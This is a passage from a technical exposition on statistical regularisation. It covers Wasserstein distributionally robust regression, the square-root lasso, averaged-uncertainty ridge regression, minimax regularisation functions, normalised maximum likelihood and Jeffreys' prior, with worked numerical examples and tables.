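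This general result makes the robust interpretation less convincing as a justification, because if almost any penalty protects against some set of errors, the existence of such a set is no reason to prefer one penalty to another. The set helps justify a penalty only if it resembles the errors that actually occur. For example, an elastic net, which combines the two penalties λ‖β‖₁ and μ‖β‖, protects against the sum of two errors, one limited separately in each variable and the other limited across the whole table. Someone who knows how the data were collected can judge whether such errors are plausible.

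### Moving a distribution

The uncertainty set can contain probability distributions instead of altered tables. This approach, distributionally robust optimisation, starts from the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n data points probability 1/n. It protects against every distribution within a certain distance of the empirical one.

The usual distance is the Wasserstein distance. Think of a distribution as a pile of earth, and of a plan for moving earth until one pile has the shape of the other. The order-p Wasserstein distance is the pth root of the average of (distance moved)ᵖ under the cheapest plan. For order ∞ it is the greatest distance that any earth moves. For a hundred widely spaced data points:

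| Change to the data | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point moves by 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Every point moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A higher order makes large movements of a few points more expensive relative to small movements of many.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, studied the whole range from order 2 to order ∞ for squared error, with errors in the inputs but not in the outcomes. They proved that the worst mean squared error within radius δ is the largest value of

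(1/n) Σ(|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖*)²,

where tᵢ is the distance that point i moves and the mean of tᵢᵖ is at most δᵖ. For order ∞, every point can move by δ, which gives adversarial training.

For order 2, the worst plan moves each point in proportion to its residual. The worst mean squared error is then (s + δ‖β‖*)², where s is the root-mean-square residual. If the limits on movement apply to each input separately, the dual norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, and the problem is to minimise

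s + δ‖β‖₁.

This is the square-root lasso, which differs from the ordinary lasso by taking the square root of the mean squared residual. For example, with two residuals of 1 and 3 and δ‖β‖₁ equal to 1, the mean squared error is 5 before the data points move. In the worst case it is 10 for order ∞ and 10.5 for order 2, where the worse-fitting point moves three times as far as the other.

Orders below 2 don't work with squared error because the loss grows faster than the transport cost. At order 1 and radius 0.1, a plan can move a thousandth of the probability by 100, which adds roughly 10‖β‖*² to the expected squared error, or a millionth by 100,000, which adds roughly 10,000‖β‖*². This increase has no limit, so every non-zero coefficient vector has an infinite worst case. Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026), in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*,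 point out that the worst case stays finite if the possible data lie in a bounded region.

Losses that grow only in proportion to the error don't have this problem. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that order 1 gives exactly the usual penalties for support vector machines and logistic regression, with strength equal to the radius. They also proved the equivalence between order 2 and the square-root lasso.

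Quantile regression is another exception. It estimates, say, the 90th percentile of the outcome by minimising a loss of 0.9 per unit of under-prediction and 0.1 per unit of over-prediction. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, showed that for every order, its worst case equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, once the intercept has adjusted. For orders above 1, they proved that no other convex loss has this property, apart from shifted and rescaled versions. The penalty's strength depends on the order. For the 90th percentile, it is 0.9 times the radius at order 1, 0.3 times at order 2 and 0.18 times at order ∞. For orders above 1, the robust and penalised fits have the same slopes but different intercepts.

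### What the error bounds are worth

To relate the robust fit to the truth, Stefansson and colleagues assume a linear model with true coefficients β₀ and noise ε. They measure the in-sample error, which is the mean squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the observed inputs. For order 2 with separate limits on each input, their condition is that δ exceeds

2 × (largest |average of xᵢⱼεᵢ| over the variables j) / (root-mean-square noise).

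The in-sample error is then at most 6δ‖β₀‖₁ times the root-mean-square noise, plus 2δ²‖β₀‖₁². With d variables, the required δ shrinks like √(log d/n), so this bound falls like 1/√n apart from the logarithm. If the true coefficients are sparse and X satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition also required for the lasso, the error falls like 1/n. The same rates hold for all orders from 2 to ∞.

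The constants are too large for the bounds to predict the error in practice. Suppose there are 10,000 observations of ten independent variables, each 1 or −1 at random, with noise variance 1 and ten true coefficients of 0.2. Then δ must be about 0.056 to meet the condition with 95 per cent probability, which makes the first bound 0.70. Least squares has an expected in-sample error of 0.001, and even setting every coefficient to zero gives an error of about 0.4. The bound for sparse coefficients is much larger than the first.

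The simulations support the rates. With ten independent variables and five coefficients equal to 3, the error fell like 1/n at orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞. With two correlated variables that break the eigenvalue condition, it fell only like 1/√n. Least squares with two coefficients has an in-sample error of at most 2σ²/n on average, however correlated the variables are, so the slow rate in the second design comes from the bias that the robust fit introduces.

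### Choosing the radius

In all these equivalences, choosing the penalty's strength means choosing the size of the uncertainty set. If the errors are real measurement errors, the precision of the instruments may determine that size. More often the set represents the difference between the sample and the population, and its size has to be chosen by statistical methods.

The most direct way to choose the radius is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 per cent probability. When the set does contain it, the fitted model's expected loss on new data is no greater than its worst-case expected loss over the set. However, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and its population typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, so in ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

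Blanchet and colleagues choose the smallest radius for which the set contains, with 95 per cent probability, at least one distribution under which the true coefficients minimise the expected squared error. This is a weaker requirement than containing the true distribution. In a sample, the noise is correlated with the inputs by chance, so the true coefficients don't minimise the squared error. The profile function is the least transport cost needed to remove this correlation, and the radius is its 95th percentile.

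The method is easiest to follow for a single mean, estimated here from a hundred observations with standard deviation 1. The smallest change to the data that makes the sample mean equal the true mean is to shift every observation by the gap between them. This gap is below 0.196 in 95 per cent of samples, so the radius is 0.196. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

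For the square-root lasso, the exact percentile depends on the unknown coefficients, so Blanchet and colleagues replace it with an upper limit. The procedure with Gaussian noise is to:

1. Estimate the matrix of average squares and products of the inputs.
2. Draw many Gaussian vectors with that matrix as their covariance, and find the 95th percentile of each vector's largest absolute entry.
3. Multiply the percentile by √(π/(π − 2)), about 1.66, and divide by √n.

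For settings with many variables they give the formula

δ = (π/(π − 2)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2d)/√n,

where 1 − α is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. Its constant is about 2.75 instead of 1.66.

These choices are cautious. With ten uncorrelated variables of variance 1, the procedure shrinks every non-zero coefficient by at least 4.6 of its least-squares standard errors, and the formula shrinks it by at least 7.7. If none of the variables had an effect, a threshold of 2.8 standard errors would be enough to keep all ten estimates at zero 95 per cent of the time. Blanchet and colleagues nevertheless report that their choice performed about as well as cross-validation on simulated and real data, without having to refit the model at many penalty strengths.

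Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *The out-of-sample prediction error of the square-root-LASSO and related estimators*, return to bounding the error on new data but use a weaker distance, a type of max-sliced Wasserstein metric. It compares two distributions along one direction at a time and takes the largest difference. This suits linear regression because the prediction error depends on the data only through a single weighted sum of the outcome and inputs. They derive a penalty strength that guarantees good out-of-sample prediction, but describe it as an oracle recommendation.

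Meng and colleagues observe that in most applications, users choose the radius by cross-validation. This may well give good predictions, but it picks the radius that gives the smallest error on held-out data. That radius no longer describes the errors the user wanted protection against, and it has no stated probability of covering the truth.

### Why the square root helps

The ordinary lasso needs a penalty strength proportional to the noise level, which the statistician often doesn't know. *Square-Root Lasso* (Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang, 2010) proposed taking the square root of the squared-error loss to avoid this problem, and did not start from robustness.

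To see how it works, take one variable with mean square 1, a positive least-squares coefficient b, and least-squares residuals with root mean square s₀. A coefficient β has a mean squared residual of s₀² + (b − β)². The ordinary lasso with strength λ on this scale shrinks b by λ/2, whatever s₀ is. The square-root lasso minimises

√(s₀² + (b − β)²) + δ|β|,

and setting the derivative to zero shows that it shrinks b by δs₀/√(1 − δ²), or to zero if b is smaller than that. With δ = 0.1, the shrinkage is 0.1 when s₀ is 1 and 0.5 when s₀ is 5. The same δ therefore works at both noise levels.

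When there is no noise, the square-root lasso doesn't shrink b if δ is below 1. *Pivotal estimation via square-root Lasso in nonparametric regression* (2011) notes that the ordinary lasso, at any positive strength, can't recover non-zero coefficients exactly from noiseless data. Belloni and colleagues proved that with k relevant variables out of d, the root-mean-square prediction error of the square-root lasso falls like σ√(k log d/n). This is the same rate as the lasso achieves with a known noise level, and the result doesn't require Gaussian noise.

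Stefansson and colleagues showed that a single choice of δ achieves their rates at any noise level for every order from 2 to ∞. For adversarial training, this is because the mean absolute residual multiplies the penalty in the expanded formula above. A user still has to choose δ, and the best value for prediction depends on how large the true coefficients are relative to the noise.

### Averaging the errors instead

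Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, argue that planning for the worst error in the set can be too conservative. They instead average the squared misfit over the set, giving every error matrix the same weight. The result is exactly ridge regression, with both the misfit and the penalty squared.

Suppose each entry of X has an independent error, uniform between −ρ and ρ. The errors have mean zero, so they don't change the average residual. Each has variance ρ²/3, so the average squared residual of observation i is rᵢ² + (ρ²/3)‖β‖². Summing over the n observations gives a ridge penalty of strength nρ²/3.

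Averaging over the errors gives a much milder penalty than taking the worst case. For the earlier data point, with residual 1 and coefficients (1, 2), errors of up to 0.1 in each input give an average squared residual of 1.017 and a worst case of 1.69. With errors of up to 0.01, the average adds 0.0002 and the worst case adds 0.061. Reducing the errors tenfold therefore reduces the averaged penalty a hundredfold but the worst-case increase only about elevenfold.

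Bertsimas and Ma proved the result for several standard sets that are symmetric about zero, and showed that it fails for sets without this symmetry. If the errors tend to be positive, for example, they shift the data by their average as well as adding a penalty.

The experiments used ten public data sets with errors added, four kinds of uncertainty set, six error sizes and ten random draws, for a total of 2,400 runs. On held-out data, the averaged method's mean squared error was on average 0.4 to 0.9 per cent lower than the worst-case method's. In tests on synthetic data, this advantage shrank as the sample size grew.

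This is weak evidence against planning for the worst case. The experiments drew the errors at random from the uncertainty set, which is the situation that averaging assumes. The worst-case method minimised ‖r‖ + λ‖β‖, whose solutions are also ridge estimates, so the two methods differed only in how strongly they shrank the coefficients. A fairer test would include unusually damaging errors, such as those from an instrument that reads too low for exactly the people whose outcomes are high.

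Ridge regression also follows exactly from a worst-case problem in which the errors at each data point must average to zero, according to a theorem by Li and colleagues that Bertsimas and Ma restate. For the same data point, let the mean squared length of the error be at most 0.01. Errors that average to zero can't push the residual systematically in one direction, so the expected squared residual is at most 1 + 0.01‖β‖² = 1.05. Without that requirement, an error of length 0.1 can raise the squared residual to 1.50. Much of the difference between the averaged and worst-case penalties therefore comes from whether the errors can line up with the residuals.

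### Huber's loss

Huber's minimax result of 1964 also deals with faulty data, but it changes the measure of misfit instead of adding a penalty. Huber assumed that most observations have Gaussian noise, while a small fraction come from an unknown symmetric distribution that may produce much larger errors. Among estimators of the mean, the one with the smallest worst-case variance in large samples uses a loss that is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. If the loss becomes linear at 1.5, a residual of 10 has a loss of 27.75, compared with 100 under squared loss. The linear part limits the influence of outliers without pulling the estimate towards zero or any other preferred value.

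The penalties in this section protect against small errors throughout the inputs. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) likewise distinguishes the perturbations studied in robust optimisation from the gross corruptions studied in robust statistics. The square-root lasso, for example, squares the residuals before averaging them, so one badly wrong outcome can still ruin the fit. Huber's loss handles that case much better, but Bertsimas and Copenhaver warn that estimators of this type perform very poorly when the inputs also contain gross errors.

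## Deriving the whole penalty from the class

The earlier sections started from familiar penalties and used the worst case to set their strength or to choose between two shapes. One can also derive the penalty itself from the worst case. This section covers three such constructions, for regression coefficients, whole statistical models, and signals such as images. Each uses its own criterion, so a penalty that is optimal under one need not be optimal under another.

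### Which function of the norm?

Ridge regression penalises the square of a norm and the lasso penalises a norm itself. Deswarte and Lecué (2018), in *Minimax regularization*, observe that this choice mostly follows computational convenience, and they look for the function of the norm that the theory of worst cases would recommend. Their estimate is the β that minimises

mean squared residual + Ψ(‖β‖),

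where the norm is fixed in advance and the function Ψ is to be found. The data are n observations of d independent standard Gaussian predictors, with Gaussian noise of known variance σ².

The definition of a good Ψ uses the smallest ball that contains the truth β*, which is the set of all β with ‖β‖ ≤ ‖β*‖. The minimax rate over a ball is the smallest squared error, up to a constant factor, that some estimator stays below with probability at least ¾ at every truth in the ball. Ψ is a minimax regularisation function over a set of truths if there is a single constant g such that, for every β* in the set, the penalised estimate has a squared error of at most g times the minimax rate over the ball that just contains β*, again with probability at least ¾. (The definition also allows other probabilities.)

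The estimator is therefore compared with an oracle that is given ‖β*‖. The statistician doesn't have to choose a bound on the norm, but the estimator must be nearly minimax over every ball at once.

To see how large Ψ must be, compare the penalised misfit of some candidate β with that of the truth. The difference is the sum of three terms:

1. The average of (x·(β − β*))² over the observations. If the predictors are well behaved, this is close to the squared distance between β and β*.
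2. A noise term, which can be negative, and whose size grows only in proportion to that distance.
3. The difference in penalty, Ψ(‖β‖) − Ψ(‖β*‖).

If the sum is positive, β can't be the estimate. Far from the truth, the first term outweighs the noise and no penalty is needed. Only within some distance r of the truth can noise make β look better than β*, and then by no more than about r². A penalty of about r² is thus enough to keep the estimate from straying into a much larger ball than the one that contains the truth. The distance r depends on the radius ρ of the ball, because a larger ball contains more vectors that happen to fit the noise. This gives

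Ψ(ρ) = c₀r(ρ)²,

where c₀ is a constant. Once the estimate is in roughly the right ball, the penalty has little further effect, and the estimate does about as well as least squares restricted to that ball.

Deswarte and Lecué calculate r(ρ) from the Gaussian mean width w(ρ, r), the expected largest value of g·β, where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables and β ranges over the vectors of ordinary length at most r in the ball. They take r(ρ) to be the larger of two values of r. The noise stops mattering at the first, where σw(ρ, r) equals a constant times r²√n, and the predictors become well behaved at the second, where w(ρ, r) equals a constant times r√n.

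### The answer for the sum of absolute coefficients

For the norm used in the lasso, ρ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The part of r² that comes from the noise is then, up to constants:

| Range of ρ | Noise part of r² |
|---|---|
| Below σ√(log d/n) | σρ√(log(ed)/n) |
| Between the two limits | σρ√(log(eσd/(ρ√n))/n) |
| Above σd/√n | σ²d/n |

The part that comes from the predictors is zero if n is well above d, and

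ρ² log(ed/n)/n

if n is well below d. Ψ is proportional to the larger of the two parts. With a thousand coefficients, noise variance 1 and every unknown constant set to 1, it compares with the lasso's penalty as follows:

| ρ | Ψ, 10,000 observations | Lasso, 10,000 observations | Ψ, 100 observations | Lasso, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
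| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 330 | 28 |

With 10,000 observations, Ψ stops rising at ρ = 10, where the average absolute coefficient is 0.01, or one least-squares standard error. Estimation over a ball of this size is as hard as over the whole space, so shrinking the estimate has no benefit and ordinary least squares is the best rule.

With 100 observations the penalty instead grows like ρ² once ρ passes about 5.5. When there are fewer observations than coefficients, some non-zero vectors h have no effect on any prediction, and no estimator can tell β* from β* + h. The squared distance between such vectors in the ball grows like ρ² log(ed/n)/n even if there is no noise. (The lasso's exact worst case for noiseless data has nearly the same form.)

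The lasso's penalty is linear in ρ. Deswarte and Lecué recover it from their construction by taking two shortcuts. First, they calculate the width of the whole ball, ignoring the limit r on length. This makes the penalty too heavy for large coefficient vectors when data are plentiful. Second, they leave out the part due to the predictors, which makes the penalty too light when data are scarce. This omission does no harm if the truth is sparse or nearly so, as proofs about the lasso usually assume.

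They suspect the first shortcut is why standard results for the lasso contain log d, whereas the minimax rate for k non-zero coefficients contains log(d/k). With ten non-zero coefficients out of a thousand, log(ed) is 41 per cent larger than log(ed/k). They think this is a small loss to accept for a convex penalty. The middle stretch of Ψ is concave, so the penalised misfit can have several local minima, and finding the lowest may be hard.

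### Where this construction fails

No choice of Ψ works close to zero. If ρ is below about σ√(log d/n), the minimax rate over the ball is ρ², and the oracle achieves it by estimating every coefficient as zero. A statistician who doesn't know that β* is so small must also allow for a single coefficient just above this threshold, which is about as large as noise alone would produce among d separate estimates. Deswarte and Lecué proved that if an estimator achieves the minimax rate for such single coefficients, its squared error is at least ρ²/16 with probability at least one half at every β* in the ball of half the radius. This includes β* = 0, where the oracle makes no error. The result covers every estimator, penalised or not, so the theorem about Ψ has to leave out a small ball around zero.

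The theorem also leaves out cases where n is close to d, because the size of the part due to the predictors isn't known precisely there. For some other norms, the construction may fail, because least squares restricted to the ball can't reach the minimax rate even when ‖β*‖ is known.

The most serious gap for a user is the constant. The definition allows any g, so it doesn't distinguish between two penalties whose errors differ by a fixed factor, and the theorem gives no usable value for c₀.

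Data can sometimes supply a missing constant. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (Arlot, 2019) surveys a method for deciding how many variables D to include in a least-squares fit, with a penalty of the form CD/n. Each useless variable lowers the expected misfit by σ²/n. If C is below σ², adding even useless variables improves the criterion on average, so it selects nearly all of them. As C rises past σ², the selected number drops abruptly. The statistician can see this drop without knowing σ², and the best C is about twice the value at which it occurs. However, the doubling rule is for least squares on subspaces, and Arlot notes that even other linear estimators need a modified version. Applying it to Ψ would require a new argument.

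### Regret measured against hindsight

Deswarte and Lecué compare their estimator with an oracle that is given the size of the truth. A construction from data compression theory instead uses an oracle that is given the data in advance, and it doesn't assume that a true distribution exists.

Suppose the statistician must assign a probability q(x) to every possible data set x before seeing any of them. The loss is −log q(x), so it is small if the data turn out to be something the statistician thought likely. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is also the number of bits that an ideal code based on q needs to record x. A model is a family of distributions p_θ. After the data arrive, some member of the family fits best, and m(x) is the probability that this member gives to x. The regret is

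log[m(x)/q(x)],

and the worst case is over data sets x.

Take two tosses of a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads. If both land heads, the best-fitting coin has θ = 1 and m is 1. The same goes for two tails. If there is one of each, the best-fitting θ is ½, and m is ¼ for either order. These four values add up to 2.5, so they can't serve as probabilities. Dividing each by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which can. The regret is then log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits for every sequence:

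| Choice of q | Probability of HH and of TT | Probability of HT and of TH | Worst regret in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Average over a uniform prior on θ | 0.333 | 0.167 | 1.58 |
| Best fits divided by 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.32 |

The same recipe works for any model in which the sum is finite. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* credits the result to Shtarkov, who showed in 1987 that the minimax choice is

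q(x) = m(x)/Σm(y),

where the sum runs over every possible data set y. Its name is the normalised maximum likelihood distribution. The proof takes two lines. This q has the same regret, log Σm(y), for every data set. Any other distribution must give some data set a lower probability, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and its regret for that data set is higher.

The loss of the minimax choice splits into two terms:

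−log m(x) + log Σm(y).

The first is the misfit of the model's best-fitting member. The second is a penalty, usually called the model's complexity, which depends on the model and the sample size but not on the observed data. It is larger for models that can fit a wider range of data sets well. The penalty applies to the model as a whole and doesn't shrink any estimate within it, so it is used to choose between models.

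For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin model has no free parameter and no complexity penalty, and it records the sequence in 100 bits. The best-fitting biased coin takes 97.1 bits, but the penalty for 100 tosses is 3.7 bits, which brings the total to 100.8. The fair coin therefore gives the shorter description here, but the biased coin does so from 62 heads upwards.

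### How the penalty grows

For smooth models with k parameters and a large sample, the tutorial gives the approximation

(k/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫√|I(θ)| dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, a k × k matrix that measures how sharply the distribution of a single observation changes with θ, and |I(θ)| is its determinant. The first term contains (k/2) log n, so ten times as much data adds 1.66 bits per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule that counts parameters, also uses (k/2) log n as its penalty. The integral depends on the form of the model and doesn't grow with n.

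For a coin, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral of its square root is π, so the penalty is about ½ log(πn/2). This gives 3.65 bits for 100 tosses and 0.83 bits for two, compared with exact values of 3.72 and 1.32. The formula is valid only if the integral is finite, the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edge of their range and, in general, k is much smaller than n.

The tutorial also interprets the complexity as the logarithm of the number of distributions in the model that we can tell apart using the data. If a model contains M distributions, its penalty approaches log M as the sample grows. By this measure, we can distinguish about 13 coins with 100 tosses.

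Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore have very different penalties. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two economic theories of how people value lotteries, each with two parameters. In a version of expected utility theory, both parameters bend the same curve, so changing one has much the same effect as changing the other. In dual theory, the parameters control the curvature and height of a curve that reweights probabilities. With 50 lotteries, the penalty is 1.88 for the expected utility model and 5.12 for dual theory (in natural logarithms).

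Cueva then simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory. When dual theory had generated the data, every method nearly always identified it. When expected utility had generated the data, BIC chose expected utility only 48 per cent of the time, because dual theory was flexible enough to fit the noise. Cross-validation chose it 68 per cent of the time, and the minimax penalty chose it 99 per cent of the time. One of the two theories was always exactly right in these simulations, which is seldom true of real choices.

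The sum can be infinite, which is a familiar weakness. Take one measurement x of a Gaussian mean θ with noise variance 1. If θ can be any number, the best-fitting mean is always x, so the maximised likelihood is the same for every x and its integral is infinite. The statistician therefore again has to set a bound. If θ lies in [−m, m], the integral is 1 + 2m/√(2π), and the penalty is 0.85 bits for m = 1 and 3.17 bits for m = 10.

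A larger bound leads to a lighter ridge penalty but a heavier complexity penalty, because it lets the model fit more data sets. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, describe how to avoid the bound by treating the first few observations as given and calculating the regret only for the rest. This often makes the sum finite, but the penalty then depends on which observations come first.

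The sum is also hard to calculate, because the number of possible data sets grows exponentially with n. Barron and colleagues showed that when the likelihood depends on the data only through a summary with finitely many values, such as the number of heads, a weighted average of a few members of the model reproduces the minimax distribution exactly. For two tosses, an equally weighted average of coins with θ = 0.113 and θ = 0.887 is enough. In some models a few of the weights have to be negative, and then no prior produces the minimax distribution.

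### Jeffreys' prior

If the worst case is over truths instead of data sets, the solution always corresponds to a prior. Suppose the data come from some p_θ, and measure q by the expected value of log[p_θ(x)/q(x)]. This is an ordinary risk, so the argument from averages applies. For a given prior, the best q is the average of the p_θ weighted by that prior, and its Bayes risk is the mutual information between θ and the data. The least favourable prior therefore maximises this mutual information, which makes it the prior under which we expect to learn most about θ from the data.

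In large samples from smooth models, this prior approaches one with density proportional to √|I(θ)|, which Harold Jeffreys proposed for situations without useful prior knowledge. Clarke and Ghosal's *High dimensional reference priors* traces the result for models in which every parameter is of interest to a 1973 paper by Ibragimov and Hasminsky.

An approximation in the tutorial shows where the square root comes from. For the large group of models known as exponential families, an average under a prior with density w has a regret of about

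(k/2) log(n/2π) + log[√|I(θ̂)|/w(θ̂)],

where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter. This is the same for every data set only if w is proportional to √|I(θ)|. The regret is then equal to the large-sample formula for the complexity penalty.

"Asymptotically least favourable" means that the lowest Bayes risk under the prior comes within a vanishing amount of the minimax risk as n grows. Jeffreys' prior need not be least favourable at any particular sample size, and even in the limit its regret can exceed the minimax at the edges of the parameter range. For a coin, Jeffreys' prior is the Beta(½, ½) distribution. If 100 tosses all land heads, the average under this prior has a regret of 4.15 bits, compared with the minimax 3.72, and the gap approaches half a bit as the number of tosses grows. Barron and colleagues therefore describe the asymptotically minimax priors as close to Jeffreys' prior. They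 add that outside exponential families, Jeffreys' prior can also fail to reach the minimax regret on some data sets because the curvature of the observed likelihood doesn't match the Fisher information.

The coin also shows how much depends on the loss. After k heads in n tosses, the average under Jeffreys' prior gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(k + ½)/(n + 1).

For 100 tosses, the minimax estimate under squared error was (k + 5)/110. This estimate and the one under the other loss both minimise the negative log-likelihood plus a multiple of −log[p(1 − p)]. The multiple is 5 for squared error and ½ for the other loss. Switching to squared error therefore makes the penalty ten times as strong, with the same model, data and minimax principle.

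Even under logarithmic loss, the answer depends on what is being predicted. For predicting future observations from an existing sample, *Asymptotically minimax Bayesian predictive densities for multinomial models* (2011) shows that Jeffreys' prior is not asymptotically minimax when the data fall into several categories, because its risk is too high when one category is very rare. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2007) finds that Jeffreys' prior is minimax for Gaussian means, but with more than two means other priors have lower risk whatever the true means are. The raw measurements of the ten schools followed the same pattern.

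### Penalties built from a distribution of signals

Suppose the statistician has examples of the signals to be recovered, such as a collection of past images, instead of a bound on the truth. In *Optimal Regularization Under Uncertainty*, Leong, O'Reilly and Soh (2025) look for the penalty f that best suits a distribution P of signals. They consider penalties that are positive except at zero and scale in proportion to the signal, which include all norms and some non-convex penalties. Each such penalty is determined by its unit set, the set of all x with f(x) ≤ 1.

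Their criterion is the average value of f(x) when x is drawn from P. A good penalty should be small for typical signals and large for everything else. Making f smaller everywhere would lower the average without distinguishing signals from anything else, so they require the unit set to have a volume of one. Lowering the penalty in some directions then requires raising it in others.

When P has a suitable density, the optimal penalty has an explicit formula. Its unit set extends furthest in the directions where P has the most weight far from the origin. If the density depends on x only through some norm, the optimal penalty is that norm. For instance, a density proportional to exp(−‖x‖₁) leads to the ℓ1 norm, ‖x‖₁.

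With a finite collection of examples, the optimum doesn't exist. Suppose the signals are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with equal probability. Let the unit set be a cross made of two thin rectangles, each 100 long and 0.005 wide. Its area is almost exactly 1, and since each arm is 50 long, f is 0.02 at all four signals. Making the arms longer and thinner brings the average of f as close to zero as we like. Such a penalty overfits the examples, since its value is 40 at (1, 0.1), a point close to one of them.

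Leong and colleagues therefore minimise the largest average of f over all signal distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of P. The thin cross does badly on this criterion. If distance is the angle in radians along the unit circle, moving a tenth of the probability by 0.1 gives a distribution within 0.01 of P, but raises the cross's average from 0.02 to about 4. The ordinary length (the ℓ2 norm), scaled so that its unit set has area 1, equals 1.77 everywhere on the circle, so moving the signals along it doesn't change the average.

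They calculated the robust optimum for these four signals numerically:

| Tolerance ε | Optimal unit set |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Narrow spikes along the axes, close to a count of non-zero entries (ℓ0) |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | Broader spikes |
| 0.3 | Nearly a circle (ℓ2) |

The argument from averages explains why the shape becomes a circle. Spreading the four signals evenly around the unit circle moves them by π/8 on average, or about 0.39. Once ε reaches this value, the uncertainty set includes the uniform distribution. A circle has the lowest average under that distribution and the same average under every other distribution on the unit circle, so it is the minimax choice. Allowing for errors this large in effect discards the information in the examples.

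Leong and colleagues proved a simpler formula for a distance measured in a straight line. The worst average of any convex penalty f is its ordinary average plus ε times its steepest slope. They also proved that an optimum exists for any distribution when ε is positive, the cost of moving a signal is a norm, and the optimal value is finite.

Requiring the unit set to be convex is another way to prevent spikes. For the four signals, the best convex penalty is the ℓ1 norm. Moving one of the signals by about 14 degrees changed the best convex penalty only slightly. However, the method for calculating this penalty is fully worked out only in two dimensions, and images have far more.

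### Does a small average penalty mean a small error?

The criterion of Leong and colleagues measures how well the penalty fits the signals, and does not include noise, measurements or an estimate. The hope is that a penalty that fits the signals well will also recover them well, and the four signals provide a simple test of this.

Suppose that an instrument records only x₁ + 2x₂, without noise. The four signals give readings of 1, 2, −1 and −2, so the reading identifies the signal. Let the estimate be the point with the smallest penalty among those that match the reading. If the signal is (1, 0), the reading is 1. The ℓ1 norm then selects (0, 0.5), whose absolute values add up to only 0.5, and the squared error is 1.25. The ℓ2 norm selects (0.2, 0.4), with a squared error of 0.8. If the signal is (0, 1), the ℓ1 norm recovers it exactly and the ℓ2 norm has a squared error of 0.2. Over all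 four signals:

| Penalty, scaled to area 1 | Average penalty | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Thin cross | 0.02 | 0.625 |
| ℓ1 norm | 1.41 | 0.625 |
| ℓ2 norm | 1.77 | 0.5 |

The penalty with the highest average has the lowest error, and reducing the average from 1.41 to 0.02 makes no difference to the error. So a small average penalty doesn't imply a small estimation error. All three penalties go wrong because they double when the signal doubles, so they can't use the fact that every signal has length 1.

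The ranking reverses for an instrument that measures both coordinates directly with a small noise variance σ². The ℓ1 norm at its best strength then has an error of about 1.66σ², while the ℓ2 norm can't do much better than the 2σ² of the raw measurements. No criterion can determine which penalty will recover signals best without a description of the measurements. The penalty's strength is also unspecified, and a badly chosen strength can ruin the estimate whatever the shape of the unit set.

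Traonmilin, Gribonval and Vaiter include the measurements in the definition of the best penalty. Given a set of signals and a class of linear measurements, they score each convex penalty by how wide a range of those measurements allows it to recover every signal in the set. When the scores are based on the best known recovery guarantees, the ℓ1 norm is the optimal convex penalty for sparse signals. This is a stronger reason for using it than a low average value, because the score concerns recovery itself. But the result covers only convex penalties and depends on the guarantees proved so far, so a non-convex penalty could still do better, as could another convex penalty on a particular set of measurements.

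## Setting the bound, and doing without one

The minimax strength of a quadratic penalty is dσ²/R², so the statistician has to know R², the largest squared length the true vector can have. The data give only a rough idea of it. The bound has to come from knowledge of the subject, or the estimator has to work without one.

### Turning subject knowledge into a number

A bound is easiest to defend when it is stated in units that people in the field already use. Suppose the measurements in the ten schools have a noise standard deviation of 3 exam points, and no earlier tutoring programme raised a school's average by more than 6 points. Each effect is then at most 2 noise standard deviations, and ‖θ‖² is at most 10 × 2² = 40. If experts would be surprised by a root-mean-square effect above 3 points, the bound is 10 × 1² = 10.

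Few people have opinions about the length of a regression coefficient vector, but many have opinions about how much of the outcome the variables could explain. If the variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1, ‖β‖² is the variance they explain. A share p of the total variance then corresponds to ‖β‖² = σ²p/(1 − p), and the minimax strength becomes

λ = d(1 − p)/p,

in which the noise variance has cancelled. For ten variables that explain at most 20 per cent of the variance, the strength is 40. If they might explain half, it is 10.

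### What a wrong bound costs

For the ten schools, the next table gives the risk when the statistician sets the strength from one limit on ‖θ‖² and the actual value is something else:

| Limit used | Strength | Actual ‖θ‖² = 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 21.2 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 8 | 10.4 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

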